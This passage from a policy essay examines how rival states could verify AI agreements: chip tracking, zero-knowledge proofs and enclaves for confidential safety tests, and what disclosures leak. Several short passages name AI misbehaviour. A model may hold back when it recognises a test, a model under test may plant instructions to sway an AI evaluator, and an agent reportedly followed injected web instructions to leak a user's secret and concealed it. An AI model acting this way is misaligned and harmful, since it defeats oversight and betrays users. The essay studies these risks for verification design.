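Power readings therefore seem more useful for detecting whether training is happening than for measuring how much computation it uses. Detecting it is often enough. For example, if 10,000 of these chips trained a model for three days and then stopped, they did at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the threshold. The verifier could ignore that run without learning anything else about it, as long as it was not part of a longer one.

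### Tracking chips and talking to staff

Sensors can't help at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a state could spread a large training run over many modest data centres. In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. The verifier would learn how many chips the other side has and where they are, but nothing about the work done on them. It would have to trust the factories' records or watch production. Chips sold before the agreement are the weak point, because their owners would have to account for them retroactively.

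The people who build and run data centres can help with all three tasks. A large undeclared run would probably need many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, and these lists leave out many of the staff who maintain the buildings.

Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send the most relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. These visits would be routine and all the same length, so they wouldn't mark anyone as an informant. An employee could read the parts of the employer's declaration that concern her work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see, and say whether they are true. The two states would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask.

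Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they depend on the discretion of employees who know much more than whether their employer followed the rules. An employee who reports a hidden training run could also describe the training method. Agreed interview questions limit this risk only if both the employee and the verifier keep to them. Nobody knows how well the programmes would work against a state that picked a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Such a team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

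Intelligence agencies will look for violations as well, with or without an agreement. They don't need the other side's cooperation, but a third country may not believe their reports.

### What a compute threshold misses

These methods work best on very large projects. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, because smaller violations would be hard to distinguish from sampling and measurement errors. This limit is reasonable for large general-purpose models, because training them takes clusters that are hard to hide. The verifier also doesn't have to know what a model is for, which protects the operator's secrets.

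A narrow system may need much less computing power. A training run a thousand times smaller than the threshold would take about 12 days on 100 of the chips in the earlier example. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small models may often be enough for specialised military purposes, and that a powerful model might be dangerous even if its owner runs only a few copies. Scher and Thiergart add that future agreements may have to cover what developers do with a model after its main training.

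The compute threshold may or may not cover A's flaw-finder, depending on how A built it. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws came from general improvements, and a compute threshold is designed to cover such large general models. But if A built a specialised tool with a modest amount of training, it could follow the rule without ever disclosing the tool. That would make the rule easier for A to accept but less useful to B.

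Lowering the threshold would catch more of these systems, but inspectors would have to enter universities and ordinary companies, and eventually deal with consumer hardware. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues moves far towards such a low threshold, with a 16-chip limit for unmonitored groups. A fixed threshold also catches less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Baker and colleagues therefore see compute rules as a way to learn about the newest systems early enough to prepare defences, and don't expect the rules to keep any particular ability out of reach permanently. To learn this, B would need evidence of what A's new model can do, as well as evidence about the chips that trained it.

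## Proving facts about a model without revealing the model

Suppose A and B keep their compute threshold and add a rule that nobody may release a model until it passes an agreed safety test. The test might run A's flaw-finder, with its safeguards on, against 100 specially written programs and pass it only if it breaks into fewer than five.

Both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect. The developer, A, doesn't want anyone to copy its weights. The evaluator, perhaps a regulator or a body that A and B appoint together, doesn't want A to see the tasks early, because A could train the model to behave well only on those tasks.

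### A test that neither side can copy

A confidential check could work like this:

1. A gives the evaluator a cryptographic commitment to the model. It covers the weights, and also the hidden instructions, safety filters and number format, because changing any of these can change the result.
2. The evaluator gives A a commitment to the tasks, the scoring program and the pass mark.
3. Both sides read the program that will run the test.
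4. The program loads both sets of files where neither side can copy the other's, confirms that they match the commitments, and runs the test.
5. It releases a result in an agreed format, such as "pass" or "fail", with evidence that ties the result to the two commitments.
6. After release, A proves that the model answering customers is the one it committed to in step 1.

A's commitment stops it from retraining the model after the tasks are released, and the evaluator's commitment stops the evaluator from changing the pass mark after seeing the score. Each side mixes a long random number into its files before committing. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short file and test each guess against the code.

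The pilot by OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic included step 3. Lawfare supports this approach, arguing that everyone can read every byte of a program, while nobody can examine a human inspector that thoroughly.

That is an advantage, but A can read only the program, not the secret tasks, so a hostile evaluator could include tasks designed to reveal something unrelated to the safety rule. A one-word result limits the leak to one yes-or-no answer per run, while a score for every task would give away much more. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns of an extreme case where the public description of what a system must satisfy fits only one possible system. Anyone who can verify the proof could then, in principle, reconstruct the system, however good the cryptography. The paper leaves systematic ways of avoiding this as an open problem.

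### Proving every step of the computation

A can do the middle steps by running the test itself and attaching a zero-knowledge proof. This proof is mathematical and concerns a computation, unlike the warhead test, which used neutrons to compare two objects.

A model's output comes from billions of multiplications and additions, so much of the proof consists of claims that long lists of numbers add up to a stated total. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the usual way to check such claims. Sumcheck needs only about 30 short rounds for a billion numbers.

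Suppose a prover claims that four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 18, when they actually add up to 17. The verifier asks for the total of each half. The true totals are 8 and 9, so to reach 18 the prover has to lie about at least one, and says 8 and 10. The verifier draws a straight line through these two figures, placed at positions 0 and 1, and picks a random position, say 10. The prover's line gives 28 there, while the line through the true totals gives 18.

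Combining the two halves of the list in the same way (the first half plus ten times the difference) gives −7 and 25, which add to 18, but the prover now has to defend a total of 28 for this half-length list. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks from a huge range of positions, a false claim almost never becomes true by chance. When one number is left, the verifier checks it against the prover's commitment to the original list.

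Real proofs use curves as well as lines, and they work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. They also add random masks so that the verifier never sees the model's own numbers. For operations that aren't sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

The verifier learns that the committed model gave the stated output for the stated input. It has to trust the cryptography and the translation of the model into equations, but it doesn't have to trust any chipmaker, which makes the method attractive for use between rival states.

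Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate value, using numbers up to 256 bits long where AI chips normally use 8 or 16. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM, an early system for large models, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token. Another system, zkLLMPoT, is closer to a safety test because it proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. It took 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a model of the same size, counting only the operations it covers. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second.

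Newer systems are much faster. The largest model in Xia and colleagues' comparison is Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights. The vendor Attestable proved it at 53 tokens a second on one H100. *Sable* (2026) proves a 32-billion-weight model in 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM. Part of that gain comes from a better chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. The paper also reports that FlashProve, a system whose proofs are zero-knowledge, proved a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token, in a similar time per weight used.

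Such proofs now look feasible for a test that happens once per release, even for models with tens of billions of weights, though *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called them computationally prohibitive at that size in April 2026. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks of 2,000 tokens each. One chip would take nine days to prove the results at zkLLM's speed, or about ten and a half hours at Attestable's. If each attempt to break into a program takes a million tokens, proving a thousand attempts would take 100 chips about two days at Attestable's speed. A developer could afford this, though the best models probably have far more than 31 billion weights.

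The bigger problem is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets from the verifier, but not the verifier's secrets from the prover. A runs the model, so A sees every task. The evaluator can safely hand over the tasks once A has committed to its weights, but can't reuse them on A's next model.

### Running the test in a sealed part of a chip

Secure enclaves, the isolated parts of a computer on which confidential computing relies, can hide the test as well as the model. A and the evaluator would each check the enclave's attestation before sending the keys to their encrypted files. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attestation includes a short code computed from the starting software and settings, which both sides can compare with the one for the approved program.

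Researchers have proposed "attestable audits", which run AI safety benchmarks this way. Outsiders can verify which model was tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results.

Enclaves are faster than proofs, but they require trust in the manufacturer and in the hardware's resistance to attack. Shiina and colleagues do not guarantee that their system withstands attacks that exploit timing or the inner workings of the processor. They also point out that attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it keeps secrets. An approved program could still send data over a network or write it to a disk, so both sides have to read the program carefully first.

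Model size is a limit here too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that enclaves were better suited to checks on a single chip than to whole training runs, because Nvidia's protection did not yet cover large clusters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which could hold about 40 billion weights at two bytes each, but fewer fit in practice because the computation also needs memory.

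An enclave is probably good enough for a regulator and a developer in the same country, but perhaps not for A and B as rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a secure evaluation environment that releases only what the two sides agreed on. A related working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, lists defences that include cutting the machines off from networks, repeating the computation on several different kinds of computer, and wiping their memory. Repetition helps because a hidden fault would escape detection only if it gave the same false result on every machine. The proposal is for checking what work a data centre did, but a safety test could run in the same kind of environment.

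### Checking random parts of the work

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that need much less computation because the verifier checks only a small part of the model's work. The developer commits to every intermediate value of a computation. The verifier picks one value in the final layer at random, asks for all the values that fed into it, and recalculates it with the committed weights. The verifier then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, continuing until it reaches the original question.

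The researchers first considered checking single values anywhere in the model, but a substitute model's inconsistencies showed up mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. Following a path back to the question fixes this, because the developer can't alter the question.

The experiments went up to Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and generating a proof took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. The formal guarantee covers only the case where a developer swaps in a model that behaves substantially differently. More elaborate forgeries failed in experiments, but nobody has proved that they must fail. The method also shows the verifier some of the model's actual numbers, so it isn't zero-knowledge and doesn't suit A in its current form.

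*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines random checks with secrecy. The developer commits to the intermediate values of each response, and the proof recalculates a random selection of steps without revealing which ones. The method works on the deployed model itself, and each recalculation allows for the small rounding errors that the chips normally make. Full proofs usually require converting the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so they prove facts about a close copy of the deployed model.

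By default it draws 105 samples from each of three groups: the work of reading the request, the work of writing the answer, and the choice of each token. If half the work in a group is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is 1 in 2^105. A cheater could prepare many versions of a proof and submit one whose samples all miss the errors, but even 2^64 tries would give only about a 1 in 2^41 chance of finding one.

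| | What it guarantees | What the verifier must trust | Can hide the weights? | Can hide the test from the developer? | Cost and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this output | Cryptography and the translation into equations | Yes | No | 0.02 to 0.39 seconds per token for 31 and 13 billion weights |
| Enclave with attestation | The approved program ran and gave this result | The chip's maker and its security | Yes | Yes | Fast, up to about 40 billion weights on one H100 |
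| Random paths | A very different model would probably fail | Patterns seen in experiments | No | No | Milliseconds for 7 billion weights |
| Song's sampled proof | Less than half of the work in each group is wrong | Cryptography | Mostly | No | 450 seconds per response for 0.6 billion weights |

The figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable. Song's 450-second figure is for a lighter setting with 153 samples in total, and Song has not yet proved that this newest version of the system is zero-knowledge. Song also tested part of the method on a 30-billion-weight model, but the weights being checked were public.

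### Whether customers get the model that passed

Abraham and Bucknall's study of nine companies found that outsiders generally couldn't confirm that a company was selling the same model that had been tested. Without that confirmation, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one.

Song's system is designed for this step. The developer publishes a code called a model_id, which commits the developer to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. Each answer then comes with a proof that refers to that code. If the safety test used the same code, a customer could connect the answer to the test. Enclaves could also do this by attesting the software on every server, but Song notes that this ties the developer to particular chips and leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

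Song's default settings are designed to catch providers that save money by quietly serving a cheaper model. A provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song accepts this gap because the common ways of cheating affect much more of the work, while mixing models within an answer requires running both and saves at most half the cost. The gap is more serious for safety, since a developer could have an untested model write only the dangerous part of an answer. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many.

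Many safety filters are separate models that screen requests or answers. The first version of Song's system doesn't cover these either, though a developer could publish a separate code for each. If A's model passed the test only because a filter blocked its worst answers, a proof about the main model alone would leave out the filter that made it safe.

Identical weights can behave differently on different systems. Song cites research in which someone tampered with a model so that ordinary rounding differences between systems changed its answers. Such a model could pass a test on the evaluator's machines and misbehave on the developer's, so the test should use the same chips and software settings as the released product.

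### What zero knowledge still gives away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond a stated list, so the list matters a great deal. Song's has two parts. The first is what AI services already return to customers:

- the request, the visible answer and the reason it ended
- the number of tokens used, including hidden reasoning, which gives away how long the model reasoned
- how much earlier work the provider reused
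- the service tier, an identifier for the system that answered, error messages, and the timing of the answer.

The second part is public information that the proof system needs:

- when the model changes, and which version answered each request
- upper limits on the model's size, the number of samples, and the largest rounding errors allowed
- the provider's rules for refusing requests, and a log of outages.

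The weights, hidden instructions, reasoning text, internal values, number of layers and other design details are supposed to stay secret. But the current version still reveals the rough shape of some models, and Song leaves hiding the type of design for later.

This list is harmless for a model already on sale, because customers can see most of it anyway. But registering a model that nobody outside A knows about would reveal that it exists, and the amount of reasoning it uses on a task would hint at how hard the task is for it. A could hide some of this by registering a code every month, whether or not it had a new model, and by having the test program release only the result.

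Failure to produce a proof can also leak information. Suppose a rounding error inside the model prevents an honest provider from proving one answer in a million. Whether a proof arrives then depends on hidden values, and Song shows that someone who sends about a million requests can learn something from the failures. Blaming an outage doesn't help, because the supposed outages would depend on the same hidden values.

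Song's solution is to set the rounding allowances so that an honest provider never fails. In tests on five models, this worked for all of the roughly 3.8 million pieces of computation checked. But the method depends on the chips' software keeping its rounding errors within published limits, and Song found one configuration that exceeded them.

The weights must also stay secret after many proofs. If every proof revealed a few positions of the same encoded weights, anyone who collected enough proofs could reconstruct the weights. Song therefore checks those positions inside the proof, which keeps their contents hidden. A method that leaks a little with each check may be acceptable for one safety test but not for a service that answers millions of requests.

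### When the score depends on human judgement

Programs can't score some safety tests. For example, biologists may have to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that rely on an outside source, such as a person, a laboratory experiment or the web. Both sides can query the source, but neither can write down how it works.

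Chiesa and colleagues cite an earlier paper showing that quick verification is impossible for such checks in general, even when nothing is secret. Quick verification means using much less time and fewer questions than the original computation. They proved that verification that preserves secrecy is also impossible in general, even if it doesn't have to be quick.

The proof works roughly as follows. A company claims to have a secret molecule that passes 20 laboratory tests. A hypothetical table has a row for each of about a million possible molecules and a column for each test, with every result decided by a coin flip. Each molecule has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing every test, so about 37% of such tables contain no molecule that passes them all.

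A cheating company picks a row at random and behaves as an honest company would if that row were perfect. The verifier can catch the cheating company only by looking up a real result in that row, which requires naming the molecule. Since an honest company with a perfect molecule would send the same messages, a verifier that can reliably catch the cheating company also has a good chance of learning the honest company's secret.

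The result rules out a method that works for every check of this kind, but particular checks may still be possible because real test results have patterns that coin flips lack. It also doesn't apply when a program can do the whole check, as with a multiple-choice benchmark. Chiesa and colleagues cite existing systems that audit private models this way. The result does extend to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a verifier.

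They also found that if the outside source digitally signs each of its answers, every such check can be both quick and zero-knowledge, under a standard cryptographic assumption. For A's test, the biologists could sign a grade for each of the model's answers, and A could then prove that it holds enough passing grades without showing anyone the answers.

The biologists would still see the answers, which exposes much less than handing over the weights, but everyone would have to trust them to grade honestly and guard their signing keys. The same approach could help when a test model uses outside tools, because Song's proofs don't cover whether a tool's output is true. The computer that runs the target programs could sign a record of whether each attack worked.

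### What a pass is worth

None of these methods improves the test itself. If A's model broke into three of the 100 programs, a perfect proof shows only that it did so. The model might break into 60 if a customer wrote better instructions, gave it more tools or trained it further. It might also hold back when it recognises a test, and the proof would still be valid.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so METR would have learned very little from even a flawless proof of a result on one of them. Secrecy makes such weaknesses harder to spot, because outside experts can't criticise tasks they haven't seen. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing each set of tasks after retiring it.

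A pass-or-fail result also leaves out most of the information that evaluators use. METR's staff read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which they could not have learned from a pass or a fail.

Skilled testers often choose their next question after reading the model's earlier answers, so they can't commit to the whole test in advance. They also see a lot of the model's output. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to five million tokens, which a rival could use to train its own model by distillation. If the model is A's flaw-finder, a single answer might describe a flaw that A wanted to keep to itself.

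An AI system could replace the testers inside the sealed environment. Scher and Thiergart suggest having AI do substantial work on sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive final result. The AI evaluator could question A's model for weeks, follow up anything suspicious, and release only a one-word result. This would probably find more than a fixed list of tasks would, but both sides would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and the model under test might manipulate it. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, an AI agent read a web page containing instructions to send a user's secret to an outside address. The agent followed the instructions and didn't mention doing so in its answer. A's model could plant similar instructions in its replies to make the evaluator report a pass.

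Human testers could work under a rule that Shiina and colleagues designed to protect users' data. Before anything leaves the enclave, the system records its exact contents, who will receive it and why, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Logging added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took on a standard set of tasks. A could later read exactly what the testers had taken out, but the log would not stop them from taking it or remembering what they read on screen.

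## When the answer to the compliance question is itself the secret

B originally proposed that each side report its dangerous capabilities. Suppose A and B have a test they both trust and a proof system that reveals only the result. A proves its result, and B learns that A has a system that can break into 90 of 100 well-defended programs. B learns nothing about how the system works, but A has still lost much of what it wanted to protect, because B can now repair its software and start building its own flaw-finder.

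A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, so it can't help when that statement is the secret. Better cryptography won't change this, because it follows from the definition. Definitions of private computation make the same exception. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) describes settings where it counts as a breach if a party learns more than its "prescribed output", which leaves the output unprotected.

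Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, distinguish input privacy, which stops whoever processes the data from seeing it, from output privacy, which stops the recipient from working out the data from the result. Neither protects the data's owner if the result itself is sensitive. They also describe a "copy problem", in which an owner who shares information loses technical control over what the recipient does with it. They think other measures can reduce the harm but that the problem "can never truly be solved".

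In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural version of this goal, because an adversary may have other information to combine with the database's. The theorem applies to AI reports only by analogy, but B would also combine A's report with whatever its spies and satellites had found.

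### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In 2026 Google ran something close to an experiment on how long a method stays secret after its owner proves it exists. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attack would need far fewer resources than previously estimated. One version used at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time.

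The researchers wanted to tell defenders what computing resources a quantum attack would need without helping attackers. So they kept secret their circuits, the quantum equivalent of programs, and published a zero-knowledge proof. It showed that they had a circuit of a stated size that performs the attack's most computationally demanding step correctly on most inputs. They acknowledged that the wording of this claim revealed two facts about their method, though neither would surprise an expert.

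The secret lasted about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a design that needed about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. More than a hundred people and their AI agents then competed to improve such circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that by 26 July the best entry's score (qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates) was more than 50% below Google's. That entry solved a slightly easier version of the task, but a variant built for the harder version also used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than Google's circuit.

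Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains why the Google team, which included Gidney, had not expected the secret to last the year. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that one exists can be enough for them to find it. Criminals and spies also learn from the proof whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks the team should simply have published the solution.

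This case is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that knowing a solution exists is enough to find it. According to Gidney, Schrottenloher worked out the method from the team's earlier papers, one of which had described a key multiplication technique four months before the proof. A developer that had published nothing related might keep its method secret for longer. But Google wanted people to believe the statement it proved, whereas A would be harmed by the statement itself as well as by losing the method.

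### What a refusal reveals

A could decline to answer, but Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that a refusal can itself disclose something. How much it discloses depends on who else refuses.

Suppose the agreement invites each party to certify that it has no flaw-finder, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has one. A party with a flaw-finder can't certify truthfully, so it always declines. Of 100 parties in A's position, 10 would have a flaw-finder and 90 would not. If 20% of the 90 also declined, 10 of the 28 refusals would come from parties with a flaw-finder, so a refusal would raise B's estimate to 36%. If 80% of the 90 declined, there would be 82 refusals, and a refusal would raise B's estimate only to 12%.

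| Non-holders who decline | B's estimate after a refusal | Chance that B gets a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 36% | 72% |
| 50% | 18% | 45% |
| 80% | 12% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

With a sound certificate, B can put the chance that the other party is a holder at zero. But when 80% of non-holders decline, B gets a certificate only 18% of the time, so the scheme gives it little assurance. Holders are well hidden only when so many non-holders decline that B learns almost nothing about anyone.

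Non-holders also have little reason to provide this cover, since they can end B's suspicion of them by certifying. Their best excuse for declining is that certification is expensive or exposes other secrets. Better verification technology would remove that excuse, so more of them would certify and A's refusal would look more suspicious. This is an inference from the example, not a published finding, but it suggests that progress in cryptography could leave the holder of a secret capability more exposed.

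*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, describes "simulatable" database auditors, which decide whether to answer a question using only what the questioner already knows. Their refusals therefore provably reveal nothing about the data. For A, this would mean refusing all questions about unreleased cyber systems, whether or not it had any. B would then get no certificates at all, as in the bottom row of the table. A would also have to start refusing before it had anything to hide, because starting in the month of a breakthrough would reveal the breakthrough.

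### How repeated reports add up

A series of reports can reveal what no single report does. If A certifies in April and declines in July, B has a good idea of when A built its system. Dwork and Roth state a general law that someone who gets enough sufficiently precise answers can work out the private data. This law is proven for databases and applies to every method of protecting them.

A could deliberately make its reports unreliable. Suppose a random process makes each yes-or-no report correct only 60% of the time. One "yes" would raise B's estimate from 10% to 14%. But if A were a holder and reported weekly with fresh randomness, it would typically say "yes" 30 times in 50 weeks, which would raise B's estimate to 87%. A could prevent this by repeating its first random answer every week, but then B couldn't learn from the reports about anything A built later.

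Combining several parties' answers doesn't reliably hide each one. In what Dwork and Roth call a differencing attack, someone asks how many people in a database have a certain disease, and then how many people other than Mr. X have it. The difference reveals Mr. X's diagnosis. Similarly, if a group of developers published a total every quarter, a developer could reveal its own figure just by joining or leaving.

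### Reporting less, later or to fewer people

An agreement could ask for something other than an immediate capability report to B, and the table compares the main options. The verdict on disclosure to repairers draws on its track record in software security, but the other verdicts are mostly inferred from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | What A can still hide | Would a leader join? | Would B be warned in time? |
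|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on inputs | What its systems can do | Possibly, unless it expects a lasting lead | Early, but only about large projects |
| Report to a neutral body | The system, until the body acts | If it trusts the body | Only if the body acts quickly |
| Pooled report | Which party has the system | Less likely if others already suspect it | Yes, but vaguely |
| Commitment with delayed disclosure | The system, during the delay | If the delay covers most of its lead | Often not |
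| Simultaneous disclosure | Its methods | If it expects something comparable in return | Yes |
| Disclosure to repairers first | Its methods | If it wants the flaws repaired | If repairs are quick |

Under an agreement that limits inputs, A declares its large training runs without saying what the models can do. In Daley's version, A declares each run before it begins, earlier than any capability report could come. Daley thinks the two sides might plausibly warn each other if a sudden emergency response to the other's progress would hurt them more than concealment would help them, though a leader that expects a lasting advantage would still stay out. B could also guess something about a model from the size of its run, though a general model could turn out to be good at many things. If A needs only a small run to train its flaw-finder, B gets no warning.

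A might give the answer to a neutral body that it trusts more than it trusts B. This creates another well-informed party that could misuse the information, a weakness that Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body gives the United States and China everything it receives or generates. Each government can then check compliance for itself, but anything one of them reports to the body would also reach the other.

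A more discreet body would have to choose between warning B, which would expose A's secret, and staying silent, which would leave B no better off than if it had no agreement. It could report the flaws to software makers without naming A, and within one country this may work well, as the confidential channel did in Ding's model. But a rival state would probably notice a sudden wave of repairs, and A would lose the use of those flaws anyway.

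Developers can try to hide their individual answers by pooling them. Suppose ten developers, including A and B, agree that a trusted computer will announce only whether any of them has a flaw-finder. B has none and thinks each of the other nine independently has a 10% chance of having one. If the computer announces "yes", B's estimate for A rises only to 16%. But if B had given A 10% and the other eight 1% each, its estimate for A would rise to 59%. Pooling therefore protects an obvious leader least. If A and B were the only two parties, pooling would not protect A at all, because B knows its own answer and could work out A's from the announcement.

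Even in a large pool, B can start repairing its software and looking for a flaw-finder as soon as it hears "yes", without knowing who has one. Pooling protects A from being singled out for spying or pressure, but it does much less to protect an advantage that depends on nobody preparing a defence. A coarser report, such as "high" or "low" cyber capability, has a similar weakness if "high" is enough to make B act.

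**Delayed disclosure.** A publishes a cryptographic commitment to its report now and releases the report later. In the earlier example, A's advantage is worth 10 a month and lasts 20 months if hidden, but only 2 months after disclosure. If the agreement is otherwise worth 50 to A, A would sign if the delay were at least 13 months, because it would then lose at most five months of advantage, worth 50, but B's warning would arrive more than a year late.

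The commitment still has some value because A can't rewrite its report after an accident. But A could still refuse to release the report, so the agreement would need a penalty for refusing or a third party that holds a copy. Commitments would also have to follow a fixed schedule. Otherwise, making one would signal that A had something to report.

How long a delay should be also depends on whom it is meant to protect. Babbush and colleagues note that embargoes on ordinary software flaws usually last a few months, and researchers often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Those delays give defenders time to repair the flaws, whereas A wants time to use them, so the two sides could agree to the same number of months for opposite reasons.

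With simultaneous disclosure, A and B both commit to their reports and then release them together, so neither can read the other's report before writing its own. This solves the problem of who goes first, but it doesn't make the exchange equal, since a leader by definition expects to learn less than it reveals. In the same example, A loses 180 from immediate disclosure. If learning about an equally good system of B's would also be worth 180, A would need to think there was at least a 72% chance that B had one before agreeing to the exchange.

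A sealed computation could make the exchange conditional, disclosing both systems only if both parties have one. If B has nothing, it always sees "no exchange" and learns nothing about A. A could accept this much more easily, but B would get no warning when only A has the system, which is when B most needs one. The computation would also have to check that each party's system really worked, which Trask and colleagues call input verification, because otherwise B could pretend to have one to find out about A's.

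A tells the people who can fix the weakness before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and again in July 2026 after Claude found a mathematical attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers and coordinated with the US government and its standards agency, NIST, before publishing. This suits a company that wants secure software, but not an intelligence service that wants to use the flaws.

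Repairs may also come too slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, with only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also rejected 19 of 34 published reports, saying they did not describe vulnerabilities.

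These figures probably make the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software, and a flaw-finder can report flaws much faster than they can handle them.

A public repair can help attackers. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to a code change, and it built working attacks without human help. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can do the same with other public clues, which makes embargoes less effective and faster repairs more important. Users who install updates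 slowly could therefore be in more danger after the repair than before it.

Telling defenders about a weakness first does not protect anything if nobody can repair it. Bitcoin's developers could adopt cryptography that resists quantum computers, but owners who have lost their keys can't move their coins to it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins may be vulnerable.

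## How much an agreement should require rivals to reveal

B wants A's report because it expects to be safer once it knows what A has. Formal models of AI races give different results on whether it would be safer, and the reasons they differ help determine what an agreement should require.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that happens only once. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI system is safe, and an unsafe system harms every team.

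Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any ability from 0 to 1, and each cares only about winning safely itself. If neither knows anyone's ability, including its own, both choose a caution of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both abilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all caution, and the stronger team can be only as cautious as its lead allows if it is to win. With abilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the winner's caution is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With abilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the chance is 30%. The average over all possible pairs is 67%, so knowing both abilities makes the race more dangerous on average.

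Information still helps in the quarter of cases where the gap is larger than 0.5. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) builds on this with a model in which a small lead raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less hard if they are far apart, but they take less care over safety if they are close. A race with public information can therefore be safer than one in which each side knows only its own capability.

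*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more favourable to openness. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. Whenever the better firm's system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, or developing no faster than safety research advances.

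Their results depend on four other quantities:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
- λ is the yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research. It is constant here, although Fudenberg and Koh also let it rise as the gap widens.

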